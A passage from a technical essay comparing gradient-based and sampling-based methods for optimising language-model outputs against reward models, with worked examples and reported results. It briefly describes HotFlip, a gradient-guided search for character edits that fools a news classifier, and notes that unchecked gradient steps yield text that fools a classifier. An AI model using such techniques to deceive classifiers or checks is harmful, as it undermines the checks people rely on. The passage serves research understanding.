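ReinMax doesn't need to visit both tokens on each draw. It takes the slope $s$ at the drawn token and changes the weight. For two tokens, with $q = (p + x)/2$, the estimate is

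$$\hat g = 2s\,q(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}s\,p(1-p).$$

Drawing token 1 gives $+0.44$, drawing token 0 gives $-0.09$, and the average is $+0.016$. The extra computation is negligible. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier estimators on several small benchmarks.

ReinMax's lower bias comes with more noise. Its standard deviation in the example is 0.212, almost twice that of the score-function estimator without a baseline. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured the same effect while training an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) whose compressed code was a set of discrete choices. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They traced the noise to the weight $q$, which depends on the draw, and proposed two variants that smooth it. One averages over many sets of Gumbel noise that would have produced the drawn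 token, and the other uses such an average as a correction term. Both variants trained better autoencoders than ReinMax, but they brought back some bias, and the averaging makes them about three times slower.

### Keeping the score function and borrowing the slope

The reward gradient can also serve as a baseline, which corrects the score-function estimate. If the correction's average is known, one can subtract the correction from each draw's estimate and add the average back. The estimate then remains unbiased however wrong the gradient is. Statisticians call such a correction a control variate.

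*MuProp* (2015) does this with a straight-line approximation to the reward. As Jang and colleagues describe it, the line touches the reward curve at the average input, which in the example is $x = 0.2$, where the slope is −0.5. The line predicts the rewards of the two tokens poorly. A draw of token 1 gives a gradient estimate of $+0.432$, and a draw of token 0 gives $-0.088$. The average is still $+0.016$, but the standard deviation rises from 0.113 to 0.208. The misleading slope that reversed the sign of the straight-through estimate therefore only means that this method needs more samples. When the reward is closer to a straight line, the same correction removes most of the noise. *MuProp* significantly outperformed straight-through on some tasks.

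REBAR, the method of Tucker and colleagues, uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation as the control variate instead of a straight line. During training it adjusts the strength of the correction and the temperature to minimise noise, and neither adjustment can introduce bias. On small image models it had the least noise of the unbiased methods tested and generally trained faster. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a plain relaxed step. When random choices depend on earlier ones, as tokens do, the basic method needs a separate pass for each successive layer of choices, which would take a lot of computation for a tune of 256 tokens.

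### The first-order token swap

Instead of pushing a gradient back to the logits, one can use it to decide which token to try next. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_{\text{new}}$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$r(\text{new}) \approx r(\text{old}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_e r.$$

A single backward pass estimates how every possible replacement at every position would change the score. The program then runs the reward model on the texts produced by the most promising swaps and keeps a swap only if the actual score rises.

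The method comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which looked for small spelling changes that would make a network misclassify news stories. It differentiated the classifier's loss with respect to the one-hot vectors, which amounts to the formula above, and ranked all single-character changes by the estimated rise in loss. Since the best change depends on those already made, it recomputed the gradient after each change and kept the ten most promising partial solutions. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, the search made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Random character changes were much less effective. The gradient estimates were therefore good enough to find changes that fool the classifier, at least for single characters.

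These estimates are the same straight-line guesses as in the straight-through estimator, and they can fail in the same way. Starting from token 0 in the example, the estimated score of token 1 is $0.2025 - 0.9 = -0.6975$, but its real score is 0.3025. With only one alternative, the program might check token 1 anyway and find the improvement. Checking also lets the program reject bad swaps with good estimates, but in a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with an estimate this poor would never reach the shortlist to be checked.

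Lin and colleagues built the estimates into REINFORCE. Their setting was a generative adversarial network, where the generator tries to write sentences that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones, so that the discriminator acts as a reward model. For each sampled sentence, TaylorGAN estimates the rewards of neighbouring sentences that differ by one token and lets them all contribute to the update. A replacement $u$ for the token $v$ counts in proportion to

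$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|e_u - e_v\|^2}{2\Lambda^2}\right),$$

so tokens with distant embeddings, for which the estimate is least reliable, count for little. The bandwidth $\Lambda$ sets what counts as distant. As it shrinks to zero, only the sampled sentence matters and the method becomes REINFORCE. As it grows without limit, every token counts equally and the method becomes the straight-through estimator. In the two-token example, a small bandwidth would all but switch off the harmful guess of −0.9.

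Lin and colleagues trained their text generator from random weights on news sentences of up to 50 tokens, in batches of only 64. It beat earlier adversarial text generators on several measures of quality and variety. They also restricted the discriminator during training so that its score couldn't change too sharply from one embedding to another. This made the straight-line estimates more reliable than they might be for an existing reward model trained without such limits.

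TaylorGAN uses the estimated rewards in the update without checking them. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) restores this check by adding one stage to GRPO. After the generator has produced a group of samples, the program estimates the reward of every one-token change to every sample and discards changes to which the generator gives a probability below 1 in 10,000. It then computes the exact rewards of the few changes with the highest estimates. If a changed sample has a higher reward than its original, it replaces the original in the group, and GRPO continues as usual.

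Their task was to write eight tokens connecting the opening of a story to a later passage. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen language model, Qwen3-14B, gave to the new tokens and the passage that followed. Before any training, the researchers compared ways of choosing which changes to score:

- Random changes brought no improvement over the original samples.
- Changes that the generator itself found most probable did better.
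- The gradient estimates combined with the probability limit did best at every budget. With one change per prompt, the best sample in the group was about 2.7 times as probable as under the next-best rule, and with 128 changes about seven times.

In training, Renard and colleagues compared four samples plus four checked swaps against ordinary GRPO with eight samples, so both methods computed the exact reward of eight texts per prompt. Over five runs, the best of eight test samples was consistently better with the swaps, and the samples stayed more varied. The average reward was about the same, sometimes slightly higher for ordinary GRPO. So the swaps helped the generator find occasional excellent answers without improving its typical answer. The comparison leaves out the compute used by the extra backward pass, which Renard and colleagues describe as small, and they did not match the running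 times.

This experiment favoured the gradient because the generator started from the same model that supplied the reward, and because that reward was a language model's log-probability rather than a network's prediction of what people like. The update is also biased, because GRPO treats the changed texts as if the generator had sampled them. But it uses the actual rewards of these texts, whereas TaylorGAN only estimates the rewards of neighbouring texts.

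### What each method needs from the reward model

| Method | Input to the reward model | What the method uses | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | Finished text | Score | Not needed |
| Gumbel-softmax | Soft tokens | Gradient | Needed |
| Straight-through | Real tokens | Gradient | Needed |
| Token swap | Real tokens | Score and gradient | Needed only for some uses |

Apart from the score-function estimator, all the methods need access to the reward model's weights, and enough memory to run the network backwards.

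The vocabulary matters because the gradient has to pass from the reward model's tokens to the generator's logits. If the generator splits "hornpipe" into "horn" and "pipe", and the reward model splits it into "hor", "np" and "ipe", the gradient on "np" has no corresponding logit in the generator. Nel avoided the problem by giving the reward model the generator's vocabulary. A developer who already has a good reward model from another family of language models would have to retrain it or find a mapping between the two sets of tokens.

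Token swaps are more flexible because editing a finished text requires only the reward model and its vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues used no generator. A vocabulary shared with the generator becomes useful when the program also checks each swap's probability under the generator, as with the probability limit that Renard and colleagues applied.

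## What theory predicts about noise, bias and long sequences

With two tokens, whether the reward gradient helped depended on the shape of the reward between them. A real text has hundreds of tokens, and nobody can inspect the shape of the reward around all of them. Several general results still suggest when gradients should work better than sampled scores, although most come from statistics and robotics, where outputs are continuous.

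### Long outputs and steep rewards

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) compares pathwise and score-function estimates for continuous random outputs. A simple case shows how much less noisy the pathwise estimate can be. Suppose an output consists of $D$ numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, currently 0, and the reward is their sum. Raising any one mean raises the expected reward by the same amount, so every component of the true gradient is 1. The slope of the reward with respect to each number is also 1 everywhere, so the pathwise estimate is exact on every draw. The score-function estimate for the first mean is the first number times the whole sum. Its variance is $D+1$, which grows with $D$ because the other numbers add noise to the sum even though they don't depend on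 the first mean. With 100 numbers, it takes about 400 draws to reduce the standard error to half the true gradient component.

For normal distributions in general, the pathwise variance is at most the square of the reward's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. This limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

The steepness does, and it can reverse the ranking. One of the counter-examples that Mohamed and colleagues plot is the reward $\cos(kx)$, where $x$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a larger $k$ packs the ripples closer together. Working out the variances for the gradient with respect to the mean gives:

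| $k$ | True gradient | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 1.58 | −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 5 | about 0 | 12.5 | 0.50 |

At $k=5$ the ripples cancel out on average, but the slope at a single point can be as large as 5. The score-function estimate depends instead on the height of the ripples, which never exceeds 1. With another reward, which has a single peak, the score-function variance can fall as the peak gets narrower, while the pathwise variance rises.

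The survey leaves out discrete distributions, so its limit doesn't cover the draw of a real token. A similar limit can be derived for Gumbel-softmax. Let $\Lambda_r$ be the reward model's steepest slope with respect to the soft tokens. A softmax at temperature $\tau$ multiplies a gradient's size by at most $1/(2\tau)$, so the variance at the logits is at most $\Lambda_r^2/(4\tau^2)$, regardless of text length or vocabulary size. (This ignores each soft token's effect on later logits, discussed below.) For the policy gradient, if scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the text has $T$ tokens, the variance at the logits is at most $B^2T$. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of the same kind for simulated robots, in which the noise grows with the number of steps and dimensions but not with the steepness of the reward.

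Long texts therefore favour the reward gradient, while steep reward models and low temperatures favour sampled scores. These comparisons use upper limits on the noise, and the real noise may be far below either limit. It is also hard to guess how steep a reward model is between tokens, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores of real texts and doesn't limit the slope. Lin and colleagues had to impose such a limit on their discriminator. Retraining the reward model every round, as Branwen did, may change which estimator is less noisy, because a learned reward can grow steeper or flatter during training, as Mohamed and colleagues note.

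### Noise that doesn't show up in the measurements

Suh and colleagues also looked at rewards with jumps, which are common in robotics, where a ball may either hit a wall or miss it. In their simplest case, the reward is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. With random noise added to the input, the average reward rises smoothly, but the slope at each draw is 0. The pathwise estimate is therefore always 0, and it looks perfectly precise because it never varies. Drawing a token creates the same kind of jump.

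Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in principle, but only the few draws that land on the ramp give a nonzero gradient. If the gradient estimate is 1,000 on one draw in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, its average is correctly 1, but a batch of 100 draws has a 90% chance of being all zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Gumbel-softmax has the same problem at low temperatures.

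Their remedy mixes the two estimates,

$$\hat g = \alpha\, \hat g_{\text{path}} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat g_{\text{score}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{V_{\text{score}}}{V_{\text{score}} + V_{\text{path}}},$$

where each $V$ is a measured variance, and it lowers $\alpha$ further if the estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments. They confirmed that weighting by variance alone fails on tasks built around jumps, but they had to tune the tolerance for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. On three standard robot-control tasks, two of them with contacts made 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual, the extra check didn't improve on plain variance weighting. Computing the weights separately for each time step and each action worked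 at least as well as anything else they tried. Noise seems to matter more than bias in those tasks.

I wouldn't expect this to carry over to tokens.

 

In the two-token example, mixing the straight-through estimate with a score-function estimate that has no baseline puts 44% of the weight on the straight-through estimate. The mixture averages −0.026, although the true gradient is +0.016. Using the mean reward as a baseline cuts that weight to 3%, and the mixture then averages +0.013. REBAR and MuProp are safer because they stay unbiased.

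### Gradients through hundreds of steps

Backpropagation through a process with many steps multiplies together one matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, for each step:

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_0} = \frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1} \cdot \frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0},$$

where $s_i$ is the state after step $i$. If every step stretches the gradient by 10%, then 256 steps multiply it by about 40 billion. If every step shrinks it by 10%, about two trillionths remain.

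Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found that for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average loss was smooth but the variance of its pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Training on gradients through 400 steps produced no useful way of walking, despite an extensive search for better settings. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, didn't fix this. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning control from a model of the environment, explains that when gradients differ so much between samples that their directions are practically random, shortening them leaves the directions random. Cutting off the gradient calculation at regular intervals did teach Ant to walk, but only within a narrow range of interval lengths. PPO performed much better than all these attempts.

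How much of this applies to text depends on what the gradient passes through. When someone edits a finished text, the gradient passes only through the reward model's layers, plus the language model's layers if the objective includes the text's probability. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers whether the text has 24 tokens or 256, so the chain doesn't lengthen with the text. Developers can also choose architectures that keep gradients stable, as Metz and colleagues point out, whereas robotics researchers can't change the physics of the system they are modelling.

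Training a generator through its own soft tokens is closer to the robot's situation. Each soft token affects the logits of all later ones, so in a tune of 256 tokens the gradient from the last token can reach the first through up to 254 others. Each step along such a path multiplies the gradient by the slope of the generator and by the derivative of the softmax. Where the generator is almost certain of the next token, that derivative is usually close to 0, so little gradient gets through. Where it is unsure, a low temperature can make the derivative large. Whether the product explodes therefore has to be measured, and Metz and colleagues measured robots, learned optimisers and packed discs, but not text generation.

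A developer can avoid backpropagating through the chain of generated tokens by stopping the gradient wherever a token re-enters the generator. The update then omits the effect of early tokens on the choice of later ones. For example, if a tune opens in a key that leads the generator into a dull continuation, the update does not penalise the opening for that continuation. The policy gradient includes this effect because it uses the whole tune's score to update the probability of every token, and it does not require backpropagation through the generated tokens.

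### When all the samples score alike

The policy gradient has a weakness that more samples can't fix. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a prompt $x$ with rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,T\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $T$ is the number of output tokens, $\gamma$ measures how much a change in the weights can change the logits, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the generator's outputs. If nearly all the outputs get similar rewards, the gradient is close to zero, even if the outputs are all bad.

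Suppose the right token has a probability of $p = 0.001$ and earns a reward of 1, while every other token earns 0. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the right token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 if $p$ were 0.5. With GRPO and groups of four, about one group in 250 would contain a rewarded sample, and the rest would produce no update from the reward.

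Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little to raise those rewards. Controlled experiments showed that the problem persists even with sufficient exploration. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of each batch, but this doesn't help because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the batch. PPO has the same weakness. Higher learning rates, a different temperature and a bonus for randomness were not enough to fix the problem. A short phase of imitation worked better. On some datasets, training first on example answers for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after imitation on all of them.

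A reward gradient might seem to offer a way out, since the reward model can have a slope even where all the samples have the same score. But Razin and colleagues' result concerns the true gradient of the expected reward. Any unbiased estimate of it, pathwise or not, must average out to the same tiny vector. A biased estimate could be larger, but if it passes back through the softmax it meets the same obstacle. As an appendix to *∇-Reasoner* shows, the gradient for a token's logit is

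$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i\left(g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j\right),$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to token $i$'s entry in the soft token. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of the push that its slope calls for.

Methods that edit embeddings or swap tokens don't have the factor $p_i$. A first-order swap can propose a token that the generator would almost never write, and one run of the reward model can check it. This improves the text but not the generator, which can then learn to imitate the improved text. The gradient for imitation doesn't vanish just because the generator's own samples get similar scores. If the swaps find texts that really are better, this is a better argument for Branwen's plan of optimising tunes and then training on them than the ones he gave.

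### Moving the samples instead of the weights

Editing samples and training a generator are more closely related than they look. The KL-regularised objective has a known best solution. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, it is the distribution

$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the reference model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two tunes are equally probable under the reference model and score 1.5 and 0.5, then with $\lambda = 1$ the ideal generator writes them in the proportions 73 to 27.

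This distribution is also $e^{-\mathcal{L}(y)}/Z$, where $\mathcal{L}(y) = -\log \pi(y) - \lambda r(y)$ is the loss that *∇-Reasoner* lowers for a single answer. Physicists have long known how to sample from such a distribution. One lets a particle drift down the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ while random kicks push it about:

$$dy = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(y)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is Brownian noise. The theorem in *∇-Reasoner* applies this to language models. Its proof follows the steepest descent of the KL-regularised loss in the space of whole distributions, and shows that a cloud of particles moving by this equation spreads in the same way. Samples that start from the reference model and move like this for long enough end up distributed as if they came from the ideal generator, with no change to any weights.

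The theorem assumes that a text can be any point in a continuous space and that the language model assigns a density to every point. It also assumes random noise, infinitely small steps, unlimited time and eventual convergence. The algorithm as run meets none of these conditions. It takes 20 straight-through steps on the logits and adds no noise. Without noise, a sample that starts at the worse tune either moves to the better one or, if a ridge separates them, stays where it is. The split between better and worse tunes would then be 100 to 0 or 50 to 50, instead of 73 to 27.

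Adding noise and running for longer would still not make the theorem hold for real tokens. A sample from a continuous distribution almost never lands exactly on a token's embedding, so a program has to round it to the nearest one. The probability of sampling each token then depends on the loss throughout the region around it, where the language model and the reward model were trained on no data. Two tokens with equal rewards and equal probabilities under the language model could be sampled at very different rates because one has a wider region of low loss around it. A sampler that moves only between real tokens can reach the right distribution if it accepts each proposed swap with the probability given by the Metropolis rule. *∇-Reasoner* instead accepts a changed token only when the resulting answer has a higher reward, which favours good answers but doesn't reproduce $\rho^*$.

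### The part that needs no sampling

Li, Li and Liu (2025), in *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs*, split the gradient of the same objective in a way that shows where a reward gradient could help. They write it as a cost to minimise, the KL divergence minus $\lambda$ times the reward. Let $c_t$ be the log of the ratio between the generator's probability for token $t$ and the reference model's. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient is

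$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{k>t} c_k - \lambda r\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right],$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The left-hand term is the gradient of the KL divergence at that position. A program can compute it exactly for any context by summing over the vocabulary, because both models already produce a probability for every token. If the generator gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference model gives them 0.5 each, the gradient is +0.22 for the first logit and −0.22 for the second, with no sampling noise. Lowering the divergence therefore moves the generator's two probabilities back towards equality.

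The right-hand term contains the reward and the divergence at later positions, and must be estimated from samples. The noise in this estimate grows with the length of the text. Li and colleagues suggest discounting the later divergences to reduce the noise, though this adds some bias. They report no experiments, and they treat the reward as a black box.

A reward gradient could replace some sampling with linear estimates, but their errors would enter the only part of the update that contains the reward.

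## Experiments that revise a sequence while the weights stay fixed

Since 2019, several groups have tested, on English text, methods very similar to Branwen's proposal that use a gradient to improve one output at a time while the generator's weights stay fixed.

The natural rival is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also leaves the weights alone, and it needs only scores. But it can only find what the generator already writes. If a good answer has probability $\sigma$, then N samples contain at least one with probability

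$$1 - (1-\sigma)^N.$$

If a generator writes a particular answer once in a hundred tries, the chance that at least one of 64 samples contains it is 47%. For an answer it writes once in a thousand tries, the chance is 6%. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* that following a gradient could lead from a bad answer to a good one that sampling would almost never reach.

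### Activations, logits or embeddings

PPLM, the method that Branwen pointed to, changes a language model's activations as it generates text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used it to steer a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters towards a topic or a sentiment. In place of a reward model, they used a list of words on the topic or a one-layer classifier, both of which are much smaller. Before drawing each token, the program takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on the keys and values, the stored activations that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It then draws a token from the altered probabilities, so it never has to convert an optimised vector back into text. The drawback is that it can't revise tokens it has already written.

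Unchecked, such steps soon lead to nonsense that fools the classifier. The program therefore penalises KL divergence from the unmodified model, mixes the altered probabilities with the original ones and throws out repetitive passages. Human judges then decided how many passages had the intended topic or sentiment:

| | Unaltered GPT-2 | Best of several samples | Gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
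| On topic (%) | 11.1 | 15.8 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Right sentiment (%) | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |

The gradient was far more effective than sampling at controlling topic, but no better at controlling sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often writes positive or negative sentences without steering, so a few samples are likely to include one. In the sentiment test, the gradient also lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, and picking among several steered samples raised it only to 3.29.

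This early work includes a direct comparison with reinforcement learning. Judges saw passages from PPLM, using both gradients and sampling, next to passages from a GPT-2 tuned to write positively with Ziegler and colleagues' method. They rated 84.4% of PPLM's passages as positive, but only 13.3% of the tuned model's. However, a separate classifier rated 77.8% of the tuned model's passages as positive, so showing the passages side by side probably exaggerated the gap by making mildly positive passages look neutral next to very positive ones.

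*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) came closer to Branwen's idea by revising every position at once. COLD treats the logits of the whole text as adjustable numbers and moves them by gradient steps with random noise added, as in the Langevin equation of the previous section. One term in the objective favours fluent text by pulling the distribution at each position towards the language model's prediction. Other goals could outweigh that term, so when COLD turns the logits into text, it considers only the language model's most probable tokens at each position, with exceptions for required words.

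One test of COLD was to write the missing middle of a short story. Judges gave its versions 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.70 for text GPT-2 wrote from the opening alone and 2.87 for an earlier gradient method. COLD scored slightly lower than plain GPT-2 on grammar, at 4.44 against 4.57.

MuCoLa, also from 2022, takes noisy gradient steps on the embeddings and moves each result onto the embedding of a real token. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) compared it with COLD and a new method on a task that required including a given keyword. MuCoLa and COLD always included the keyword, but a grammar classifier gave their sentences average probabilities of only 0.25 and 0.21 of being grammatical. The new method included the keyword 99% of the time and averaged 0.73 on the grammar measure.

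The new method uses the reward gradient to propose a real token for each position, much like a first-order swap, so it never has to turn an optimised vector into text. The language model then rewrites the text from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from those of the proposed tokens. The program repeats this several times and keeps the version that best meets the goal. The method generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, a 2023 predecessor, because its gradient stops at the finished text, while BOLT backpropagates through the generation itself.

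The older methods lost less on sentiment, where many different wordings will do. MuCoLa's text scored 0.68 for grammar and COLD's scored 0.73, compared with 0.86 for the new method. All these experiments used small classifiers or word-matching scores, mostly on short texts, so they don't show how well a gradient works with a general reward model.

### SEA: revising a whole answer

Yuan and colleagues applied COLD's approach to a modern reward model in SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation). The base model first writes an answer, and its logits become the starting point. Each step then adds random noise and moves all the logits up the gradient of the answer's log-probability plus a weighted reward. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would lower the reward, but the measured rewards went up. The straight-through method lets the gradient pass through the discrete choice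 of tokens. The main experiments optimised four starting answers in parallel.

SEA optimises a fixed number of positions, so the resulting text may break off in mid-sentence or ramble to fill the space. To repair this, SEA gives the optimised text back to the language model with an instruction to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences, and uses the rewritten version as the final answer.

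The generators were Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the reward model had 3 billion. These are some of the results:

| Test | Generator | Untouched | Best of 64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 520 harmful requests (%, lower is better) | 1B | 66.0 | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| Truthful answers to 100 trick questions (%) | 8B | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| School maths, 200 problems (% correct) | 1B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 57 | 58 |
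| Competition maths, 200 problems (% correct) | 1B, instruction-tuned | 27.5 | 16 | 32 |

The drop in harmful answers is large, but the maths results are harder to interpret. On the school problems, SEA's average reward was 7.28, compared with 1.78 for best-of-64, yet SEA solved only two more problems out of 200.

The best-of-N baseline seems to be flawed on the competition problems. The untouched model's single answers averaged a reward of 6.19, while the best of eight samples averaged 4.84. Choosing the best of eight can't lower the average reward if all the answers come from the same distribution. The single answers must therefore have come from different settings, probably less random ones, so SEA's lead over best-of-N on this test is weak evidence that the gradient helps.

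Some of SEA's answers read badly even after the rewrite. When asked what CERN did in 2012, the untouched 1-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 both described the discovery of the Higgs boson fluently. SEA's answer called the boson "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model of particle physics".

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) later tested SEA on a stronger generator, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Lin and Zhang took 150 prompts from a dataset of requests to an assistant and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The model alone averaged 8.03. SEA's gradient steps and rewrite together lowered the average to 7.34, while best-of-64 raised it to 8.67.

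SEA did improve the same model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 87.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 44.1% to 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many fields. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, SEA lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 76.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 39.5% to 30.7% on MMLU-Pro. Lin and Zhang attribute this to changing all the logits, which produces incoherent text that a weaker model is less able to repair. They had a competing method to promote, but they report tuning the settings of every baseline. Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement with Yuan and colleagues. Most of the generators Yuan and colleagues used had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and damage to the text does more harm when a model already writes good answers.

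### ∇-Reasoner: one token at a time, with a fresh completion

The two newer methods use the gradient less, only to propose a change to a single token. The language model then generates the tokens that follow.

*∇-Reasoner* starts from a complete answer and works through it from left to right. At each position it does the following:

1. It takes 20 straight-through gradient steps on the logits of the rest of the answer, to raise the reward and the text's probability under the language model.
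2. It discards all the adjusted logits except those for the current position, and draws a token from them.
3. If that token differs from the original, the language model writes a new completion after it.
4. The reward model scores both complete answers, and the new token stays only if its answer scores higher.

In one example, a man buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. When asked for the profit, the model multiplied 80,000 by 1.5 and got a new value of \$120,000, which would mean a loss. The gradient steps changed the multiplication sign after 80,000 to a plus sign. A later round changed "120" to "200", and the model arrived at the right profit of \$70,000.

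Running all this at every token would take hours per question, so the program skips tokens that the model is sure of or that have a small gradient, which removes 89% of the positions. It also stores gradients for reuse. The two models receive only the most probable token at each position, so their input and the gradient stay the same until a different token becomes the most probable. The program therefore pushes in one direction until a token changes, which makes the method closer to a token swap than you might expect from its 20 steps.

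The main tests were mathematical. For a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable answer | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Best of 8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| GRPO training | 70.8 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
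| *∇-Reasoner*, up to 8 completions | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |

Best-of-8 achieves almost all of the improvement over a single answer. On MATH-500, the remaining lead over best-of-8 is four problems out of 500, in a single run. The lead was larger for an instruction-tuned Qwen model (80.4% against 77.8%) and for Llama-3.1-8B (55.8% against 52.2%). On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, taking the most common answer beat both methods.

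The GRPO row is the most direct comparison with reinforcement learning in any of these papers, and it shows GRPO and *∇-Reasoner* roughly tied. But GRPO's extra computation happens beforehand, in training on 35,000 problems, whereas *∇-Reasoner* needs a reward model and extra completions for every question. The comparison would have been more informative if the GRPO model had also been given eight samples and a reward model to choose among them.

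*∇-Reasoner* reports up to 40% fewer "model calls" than its rivals, but generating one token and processing an entire answer each count as one call. On the 83 AMC problems, the method needed about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8, enough to generate about 200 samples per problem. The estimated running times on eight data-centre graphics cards were much closer, at 152 seconds for the method and 136 for best-of-8, because gradient steps process all positions of an answer in parallel while sampling generates one token at a time. These estimates come from replaying recorded runs under ideal conditions, with all the problems processed together.

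### GGRO: stepping in where the model is unsure

Lin and Zhang call their own method GGRO, after the title of their paper. It measures the generator's uncertainty about the next token by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is about 0.83 for the three candidates after `A2A` in the earlier example, which have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. GGRO intervenes when $H$ passes a threshold, which was 1.5 for the helpfulness test and 2.0 for the reasoning tests. An even choice among four or five tokens has an entropy of about 1.5, and one among seven about 2. So GGRO doesn't intervene as long as only a few continuations are plausible.

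These uncertain points divide the answer into segments. The generator writes a segment, always taking its most probable token, until it reaches the next uncertain point. The program then computes the reward gradient at the segment's first position and uses it to pick a single replacement token, and the generator rewrites the segment from there. Repeating these steps gives up to eight versions of the segment. The reward model scores them all, and the program adds the best one to the answer before moving on to the next segment. Only real tokens enter the text, and the generator writes everything between the inserted ones.

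With Llama-3.1-8B, GGRO's average helpfulness score was 8.75, slightly above best-of-64's 8.67. In side-by-side comparisons on 150 prompts, the judge model rated GGRO's answer better in 45.3% of cases and best-of-64's in 44.7%, a difference of one prompt. GGRO answered 94.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for best-of-64, and 54.0% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 52.5%. Those tests had only 100 and 210 questions, so GGRO's leads amount to about two and three questions respectively. With the 3-billion-parameter generator, the two methods tied on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge, and GGRO led by 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

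GGRO avoids SEA's damage to the text and matches best-of-64 with far less sampling. It was also much faster on long reasoning answers. A hundred ARC-Challenge questions took 274 minutes, against 1,092 for best-of-64, and a hundred MMLU-Pro questions took 367 minutes, against 1,293. On the short helpfulness answers it was slower, taking 252 minutes against 201 for best-of-64.

Much of the time saved comes from working in segments. CARDS, a 2024 method, also splits answers at uncertain points but resamples the segments without using gradients. It took 286 and 528 minutes on the two reasoning tests and was less accurate than GGRO, with accuracies of 91.8% and 50.3%.

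### Does the gradient make reward hacking worse?

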